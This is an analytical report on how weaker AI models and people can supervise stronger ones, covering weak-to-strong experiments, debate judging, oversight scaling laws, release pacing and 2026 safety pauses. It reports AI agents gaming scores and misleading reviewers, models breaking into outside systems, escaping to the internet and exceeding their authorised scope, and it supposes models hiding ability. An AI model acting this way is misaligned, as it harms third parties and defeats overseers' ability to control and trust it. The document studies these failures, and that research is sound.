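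That makes public oversight harder. OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, releasing better models steadily so that society has time to adapt. But Obsolete argues that people soon dismiss each small improvement as nothing new, even when the improvements add up to a lot. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete makes a similar point about safety tests that check only whether a new model is slightly more dangerous than those already available. Every model in a long series could pass such a test, and the last could still be dangerous. Staff who supervise models in small steps could make the same mistake if they only compare each model with the one before it.

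### What technical workers say about their own productivity

People who use the models for work can also estimate how much more they get done. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked separately about speed gains and value gains, which most surveys combine. A speed gain is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and a value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers with it.

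A hypothetical week shows why speed gains and value gains differ. With AI's help, a researcher spends 20 hours on main-project work that would otherwise have taken 30, and 20 hours on dashboards and side analyses that would otherwise have taken 90. Her speed gain is 120 hours divided by 40, or threefold. But she would never have spent 90 hours on the side work, which is worth only as much to her team as another 30 hours of unaided work on the main project. Her value gain is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5-fold.

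The survey's medians were close to these numbers, with a threefold gain in speed and a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. The respondents were a convenience sample, partly from METR's networks, and only about 2% of the people it approached by email replied. METR's staff, who know the research on how people misjudge these gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

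The strongest reason for doubt is an experiment METR ran in early 2025, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. AI made them about 19% slower, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply in late 2026. The error in judgment is harder to dismiss, because better tools don't make it easier to estimate how long the work would have taken without them.

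Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. The first two rows below come from Todd, and the last two from The Indian Express, which says the October figure was double the one for Mythos 5.

| Model in use | Self-reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 times (geometric mean) |
| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | about 6 times |
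| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times (average) |

Infobae describes twelvefold as the top of the range, not the average. It also reports that METR treats the answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. A researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for computing power, a long experiment or a colleague's decision. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about an earlier Anthropic survey, criticising its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

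The doubling in staff's reported gains from Mythos 5 to the October model may not be accurate. It would be if staff overstated their gains by the same factor in both polls, but the overstatement probably grows as models improve. A better model makes more side projects easy enough to attempt, which raises the speed gain much more than the value gain. The polls also used different averages and may have reached different people.

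A twelvefold gain would be consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Under the two earlier assumptions about how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, it would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 or 2.7. Much smaller productivity gains would also be consistent with the estimate, so the polls do little to narrow the range. METR recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly so it can check their forecasts against what they report a year later.

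## How large a gap can a weaker model supervise?

Researchers have tested directly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which users' and staff's impressions of a step can't settle. They have not found a single limit. In some experiments, a weak model's labels brought out most of the ability of a student pretrained with millions of times more computing power. In others, supervision worked badly even when the two models were close. The task and the training method often mattered more than the gap. Most of the gaps they tested were wider than a typical step between one company's releases.

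### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues began this line of work with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), part of OpenAI's Superalignment project. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and used base models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to a factor of ten million.

Researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best it could do on the task. The student could outperform its supervisor, rather than just copy it, if pretraining had already taught it what it needs. The labels would then only have to show it which task to do.

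The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap. With an 80% supervisor, a student might recover 30% of the 10-point gap and reach 83%. The second student scores higher even though it recovered a smaller share, so a share that rises with the gap doesn't mean that wider gaps are safer.

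| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, as two-way choices | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
| Chess puzzles, finding the best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Share falls |
| Reward modelling, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

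Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to real supervision, because developers use reward models to train their assistants. Weak labels worked worst on this task, and narrowing the gap between the weaker and stronger models barely helped.

Students fall short partly because they learn their supervisor's mistakes. On the reward-modelling task, the student's accuracy usually kept rising when the gap was small, but when the gap was large it rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

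More labels from the same supervisor may therefore make the stronger model worse. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports this in a different setting, where a student model learns to predict text from a teacher's outputs. A student larger than its teacher outperformed it only when training data were limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's.

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It lets the student depart from the supervisor's labels, which helps only if the student's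 own predictions are right.

An extra round of training worked better on reward modelling. The student read the conversations without preference labels, which added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered. Combining this with stopping training at the ideal moment brought the share to about 30–40%.

### What intermediate models gained in chess

The chess results suggested that several small steps might work better than one large one. Burns and colleagues tested this by using the weakest model to train a slightly larger one, which then labeled data for the next. Each chain had two intermediate models before the final student.

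Using intermediate models improved the results, especially for the largest students. As the gap grew, accuracy levelled off when the weakest model labelled data for the final student directly, but kept rising with intermediate models.

An invented example shows how the gain can arise. A supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%. If direct supervision of the largest model recovers 10% of the gap, that model reaches 43%. Suppose instead each smaller step recovers 40% of its gap.

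| Student | Ceiling | Its supervisor's score | Gap to bridge | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 44% |
| Second | 60% | 44% | 16 points | 50% |
| Third | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 58% |

The chain recovers about 60% of the original gap instead of 10%. The models are evenly spaced, but the gaps widen along the chain because each student falls short of its ceiling before it becomes a supervisor. If wider gaps reduce the share recovered, as they did in chess, each additional step would gain less.

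In preliminary tests, intermediate models helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This fits the earlier results, because the share recovered in those settings had not fallen as the gap grew, so smaller steps would not be expected to raise it.

### Later experiments with smaller models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with open-weight models, pairing four supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion on 15 of the original language tasks. It attributes the student's gain to complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70% and end up at 75%, because each answers some questions correctly that the other gets wrong. On this account, accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of the gap, since a supervisor that makes the same mistakes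 as the student can be less useful than an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a 7-billion supervisor than with a 1.5-billion one. But a 7-billion student with a 3-billion supervisor improved more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor, although the size ratios are similar. Larger students seem to benefit more from the same kind of supervision.

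The largest reported improvement came from changing the method while keeping the gap between the models fixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter student from a later generation of the same family. The task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%.

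The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, so some of that 97% may come from fitting the method to this test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the two best methods worked on other tasks. The first recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming results worse.

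Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's own training system to test one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had recovered 78% with the small models, but here it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's knowledge badly, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. The experiment is good evidence that the known methods were far from the best possible for the small models, but it gives no estimate of how wide a gap the new methods could bridge.

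### Weaker judges in debates

A supervisor can also use strong models to help it judge. In debate, one model argues for an answer, another may argue against it, and a weaker judge decides. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side.

Help from a stronger model can make a judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Consultants in such experiments typically argue for the wrong answer half the time.

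*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether adding a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's answers. The strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The paper scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

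| Strong model | Judge | Strong model's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain over consultancy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |

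The second and third gains are too small to distinguish from zero. In the first two pairs, the gaps between strong model and judge are almost the same, yet one judge gained 14 points (7 with a simpler prompt) and the other gained almost nothing. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had heard. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

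Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. It compared debate with a discussion in which the strong models could change their answers.

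| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, without discussion | 57.0% |
| Discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

The judges did much better with debate than alone, but they would have done as well by tossing a coin to choose between the two answers. Even with discussion, they did slightly worse than if they had always sided with the model that was more often right.

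In one set of comparisons, Jiang and colleagues kept the strong models the same and varied the judge. Discussion beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 to 4 points with the stronger ones. Discussion depends less on the judge because the judge has little left to decide. When the strong models agreed, the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so if they agree on a false answer, such a judge will almost certainly accept it.

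People may also make better judges than these weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and AI judges using the same debater, and only the humans corrected their judgments. If that holds more widely, experiments that use weak models in place of people underestimate what human supervisors could do.

### Ratings for supervisors and their opponents

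In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) told the stronger model to defeat its supervisor. They had models of different strengths play four games and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as supervisor and one as opponent. They then plotted both against the model's rating on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
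|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | Both sides improve, the supervisor faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true side | Only the supervisor improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | The opponent improves faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Only the supervisor improves | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in the debate game is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. All four figures already assume that the developer divides the gap into the best number of steps. They also come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, since the models' ratings covered only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

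In the programming game, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. The faults that worked were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, so the result is less alarming than the trend suggests.

Engels and colleagues then calculated when several small steps beat one large one. Every supervisor in the chain has to win. Let *G* be the total gap, *n* the number of equal steps, and *h* the supervisor's head start, meaning its rating advantage over an equally capable opponent. If game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

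P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10<sup>(G/n − h)/400</sup>)]<sup>n</sup>

For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives the following.

| Supervisor's head start | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Dividing the gap makes failure more likely if the game doesn't favour the supervisor, because each extra step is another chance to lose. If the game does favour the supervisor, dividing helps slightly for a gap this size and can help much more for wider ones. When the supervisor has a head start of 500 points and the gap is 1,000, taking five steps instead of one raises the chance of success from 5% to 44%.

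When the supervisor's head start is very large, the best number of steps approaches *G* × ln 10 / 400, or one step for every 174 points. In three of the four games, the best number grew with the gap, but in Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a certain range, and beyond that a single step was best again.

### Were the tested gaps larger than release steps?

The experiments measure gaps in different units, so comparing them with the release record requires a way to convert between units. Three pairs of models have known differences in both human preference ratings and Epoch Capabilities Index scores.

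| Pair | Rating difference | Index difference | Rating points per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's own test | 149 | 13.2 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, Chatbot Arena | 201 | about 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, LMArena | 40 | 7.0 | 6 |

The second rate is probably a little too high, because the arena rating comes from a later version of GPT-4o than the index score. For Burns and colleagues' experiment, the Llama 3.1 models give a separate rate of 5 to 11 index points per tenfold increase in training compute. The next table applies these rates.

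| Gap | Index points | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| **Releases** | | |
| Median step at OpenAI or Anthropic | 2.3–3.0 | 14–45 |
| Google's step to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.4 | 50–126 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | 11.6 | 70–174 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 143–357 |
| **Experiments** | | |
| Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 30–75 |
| Burns and colleagues, tenfold compute | 5–11 | – |
| Burns and colleagues, widest gap | 35–77 | – |
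| Engels and colleagues, all models tested | 18–46 | 274 |
| Engels and colleagues, 400-point gap | 27–67 | 400 |

The experimental gaps in the table range from about two to thirty times a median company step. The 400-point gap is wider than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the low success rates at that gap don't mean that supervision across one release would fail that often. A developer that supervises a new model with one several models older could still face a gap as wide as some of those in the experiments.

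These conversions are rough. Chat ratings rise less with capability once most questions are easy, which is probably why the most recent pair has the lowest rate. Game ratings also differ from chat ratings. In the debate game, for instance, debaters with higher chat ratings performed no better.

Compute is an even weaker guide. The table extrapolates the Llama trend from a roughly fiftyfold range of compute to a ten-millionfold one. DeepSeek's R1 also showed that models can differ greatly in capability despite a small difference in compute.

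The step between the two Opus models needs no conversion. It was larger than Anthropic's median step, and a critic helped Opus 4.5 judge the newer model's answers. But this result covers only one pair of models and 120 logic puzzles, and the help came from the stronger model itself.

Release-sized gaps have little effect in Engels and colleagues' formula. A supervisor that beats an equally capable opponent 99% of the time has a head start of about 800 points. A release step of 45 points would raise its failure rate from 1% to 1.3%, a step of 126 points to 2%, and the 400-point gap to 9%. A supervisor with no head start would lose more than half its games after a step of any size.

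The formula suggests that releases already come in smaller steps than a chain of supervisors needs. The best step is never much shorter than 174 points, while every single-release step in the table is at most 126, so a developer would do better to skip some releases when choosing supervisors. This assumes that game ratings rise point for point with general ratings. If they rose twice as fast, the best step would be half as long, and the largest single-release steps would exceed it.

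### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, the stronger model had no reason to resist supervision. Burns and colleagues' student models did not try to mislead their supervisors, and Jiang and colleagues assumed that their strong models reasoned honestly. Engels and colleagues instructed models to act as opponents, but note that training them to behave adversarially would be more realistic. They also note that two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

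A model that hid its ability could also distort the measurement. In the first worked example, the student recovered half of the gap, measured against a ceiling of 90%. If the strong model had deliberately scored only 76% when researchers trained it on correct answers, the same student would seem to have recovered 94% of it.

Almost every experiment also relied on tasks with known answers, which researchers need to calculate the ceiling and to tell whether a judge was right. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic for this reason, and they treat success on work that is harder to check as an open question. Known answers did not stop the AI agents that searched for better training methods from cheating. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified such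 entries.

Burns and colleagues say their setup may be too easy in two ways. Their models' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well, but there may be no such examples of superhuman abilities. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people think, so they may learn to reproduce their human supervisors' errors more readily than the student models in these experiments reproduced the errors of a small model.

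The reward-modelling test measured how often the reward model agreed with people's preferences, but it didn't cover the stage where errors do the most damage, which is using the reward model to train an assistant. Reinforcement learning would push the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, so a reward model that looks accurate on ordinary answers could still teach the assistant bad behaviour.

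## How much time was there between steps, and how was it used for supervision?

Developers have to supervise their models under deadlines, which experiments on weak supervisors don't impose. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a new main model about every two months. AI models now do part of the checking, and they can check for some faults within that interval. In 2026 both companies also paused some of their training to catch up on safety, but too briefly to change the pace of releases much.

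### Release intervals

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4's year at the top, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks. OpenAI overtook one of its own models in eight of those changes, so only about half were between rival companies.

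The intervals between one company's releases are more relevant to its supervisors. The table shows the number of days between successive main models. Release dates are from Epoch AI, except for the last model in each line.

| Anthropic | Days since the previous model | OpenAI | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 73 | GPT-5.1 | 98 |
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 42 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 |
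| Opus 5 | 57 | GPT-5.4 | 28 |
| Opus 5.5 | 60 | GPT-5.5 | 49 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |

The median time between steps is 60 days for Anthropic and 56 for OpenAI. Both companies also release other models in between. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the 57 days between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Google has released large models less often. Gemini 3 Pro came 166 days after the last update of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came 93 days after that.

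More frequent releases divide the same progress into smaller steps. At 14 index points a year, a release every 60 days brings 2.3 points on average and a release every 30 days brings 1.2, but the time available for each point is about 26 days either way. Before reasoning models, when the rate was 6 points a year, each point took 61 days.

Frequent releases can leave less time for useful safety work, because some checks take as long for a small step as for a large one. Suppose a team needs three weeks to test each model. With six releases a year, it spends 18 weeks testing. With twelve, it spends 36, which leaves only 16 weeks to improve the tests or investigate the results.

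The steps are also more uneven than the averages suggest. GPT-5.1 came after the longest wait in OpenAI's line and scored slightly lower than GPT-5, while GPT-5.2 followed four weeks later and gained almost 4 points. The interval between releases also differs from the time staff have with a model, since work on successive models overlaps and staff usually have a model before customers do.

### Rules that tied testing to the size of a step

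Some developers have written rules for how large a step may be before they have to test again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its two thresholds for a full new assessment were a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) and six months' worth of improvements from post-training and similar techniques. The first version, from 2023, had allowed only three months.

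Going by Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a fourfold increase in compute is worth about 3 to 7 index points, and six months of progress at 14 points a year is worth 7. By this rough conversion, both limits were at least as large as a typical step between one company's releases. However, Anthropic measured the rise from the last fully assessed model, so a series of small steps would eventually trigger a new assessment.

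Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this system with regular reports and more judgment. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. At the recent rate, the company releases two or three Opus models for every report.

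Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides whether a step is large enough to require an analysis.

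The one remaining numerical threshold, the "dramatic acceleration" that Anthropic may already have reached, applies to the pace of progress rather than the size of a step. It requires the pace to double. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. The earlier rate has to be based on at least three model generations, so one slow release can't lower the threshold.

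Beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers treat their own safety evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. This is the central danger of stepwise supervision, and Anthropic's answer is a very high standard of evidence and outside review. External review is required if the company has crossed the threshold and removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, half the typical interval between Opus models.

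In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the new policy broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep in practice. It also notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework attach safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, for example in cyberattacks. The size of a step between models doesn't alone determine whether the new model crosses such a level.

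### Which models supervise which

Models already help train, audit and monitor other models. Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflict with its published principles. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that trains models to show fewer faults such as sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The agents that searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels belong to the same line of work.

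The most detailed public account is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They asked AI agents to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Different models did different jobs.

| Job | Supervising model | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing and running training methods | Claude Opus 4.8 | Open models with 2–7 billion parameters |
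| Reviewing the agents' code before each run | Claude Opus 4.8 | Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Holding test conversations and grading them | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The open models |
| Creating training data | Claude Sonnet 5 | An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 |

In the main experiment, five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and submitted its code for review. It could then train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the result, and the agents shared their findings. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

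The score for each test resembles the performance gap recovered, but with the untrained model as the starting point and a perfect score as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the combined score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero.

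For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 researchers had each worked on AI safety for at least a year, but they could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the best favours lucky attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI.

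The fixes may have made the trained models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These drops passed the study's check on general ability because the check used samples too small to reliably detect losses of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Only the Sonnet 5 experiment had a weaker model working on a stronger one at the frontier. The Opus checkpoint had received some initial training on desirable behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

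This is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real hand-over. The two models are only about 2 index points apart, less than a typical release step. Sonnet 5, the weaker model, also came out a month after Opus 4.8 rather than before it, and no release depended on its work. It chose its best solution with the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which may have slightly inflated the 65% result.

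The study also shows that such a supervisor would need people's help. Staff chose the faults, built the tests and limited what the agents could do. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, though a few agents tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

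The pace of releases was no obstacle for faults that a test can measure quickly, since 60 hours is a small part of a 60-day interval. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works for days. If each of 50 solutions needed a five-day trial, testing them one after another would take 250 days. Running ten at a time would still take 25 days and use ten times as much computing power at once. Alignment work could then fall behind capability work, where feedback is easier to get, even if AI sped up both.

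### Signs that the checks fell behind

Anthropic's own tests missed a serious fault in 2026. At the end of July, the company disclosed that since April its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security exercises. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company found no single cause. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

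Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 between April and the disclosure. In a chain of supervisors, a fault that staff overlook for that long could pass through two hand-overs. However, the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in its investigation had become less common in newer production models, and the company thinks changes in training caused the decline.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Monitors often read a model's chain of reasoning because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. When the reasoning reveals less, supervisors have to rely more on actions and final answers, which are harder to judge as tasks get longer. OpenAI lost some of its ability to monitor reasoning at the largest capability jump between its recent models, about 6 index points. A supervisor matched to Astra on general capability alone would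 not make up for that loss.

OpenAI made a different decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that the tests worked, since OpenAI noticed the problem before release. It also shows that capability had moved ahead of the company's ability to make a model follow limits. Holding back a release doesn't protect against what a model might do inside the company.

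Some weaknesses had little to do with a capability gap. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A smaller step between models would not have fixed such vulnerabilities, though more time to look for them might have helped.

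### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped part of their work after these incidents and similar ones at OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
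| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |

At 14 index points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. Even a complete two-week stop would have offset only about a quarter of a typical release step, and most of these pauses were partial.

OpenAI used its September pause to make specific repairs. The pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI cut off internet access for training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own defences before it resumed training. Using existing models to test the barriers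 around future ones was a practical form of supervision, but it concerned containment and not whether a new model's goals were sound.

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" to gain an extra year or two for safety work. If a thorough check of a new model takes three months, one extra year allows four more checks and two years allows eight. The extra time would also let researchers study faults that appear only in long tasks. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported this.

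The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed the call to slow down, while Nvidia head Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example is an argument for letting each company judge when it needs more time.

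In its scaling policy, Anthropic had already set out the strongest objection to one company slowing down alone. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is an argument for a joint slowdown, but it leaves each company free to continue until the others agree.

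Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic makes a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control or loses its lead. Companies have stayed at the top of the index for a median of seven weeks, so they will seldom have such evidence. The policy doesn't forbid pauses in other cases, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider them.

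It is also unclear what pace companies should slow down from. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, so halving it would give the company's supervisors only about as much time per point as they had before October 2025.

Two months after Amodei's essay, the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic has slowed down. ETV Bharat contrasts his appeal with the acceleration that METR found, but METR's estimate covers the whole period since October 2025, and its data collection ended less than seven weeks after the essay. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would slow progress within the next year. If that is right, the time per point will grow only if companies or governments decide to lengthen it.

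## Can past steps be used to predict the size of later ones?

Past steps predict the size of the next one or two fairly well, but they predict poorly after a new training method arrives or once AI does most of the research itself. Researchers were arguing over whether AI would advance gradually or in leaps years before GPT-4, and the record since then settles only part of that dispute.

### Why progress might stay gradual

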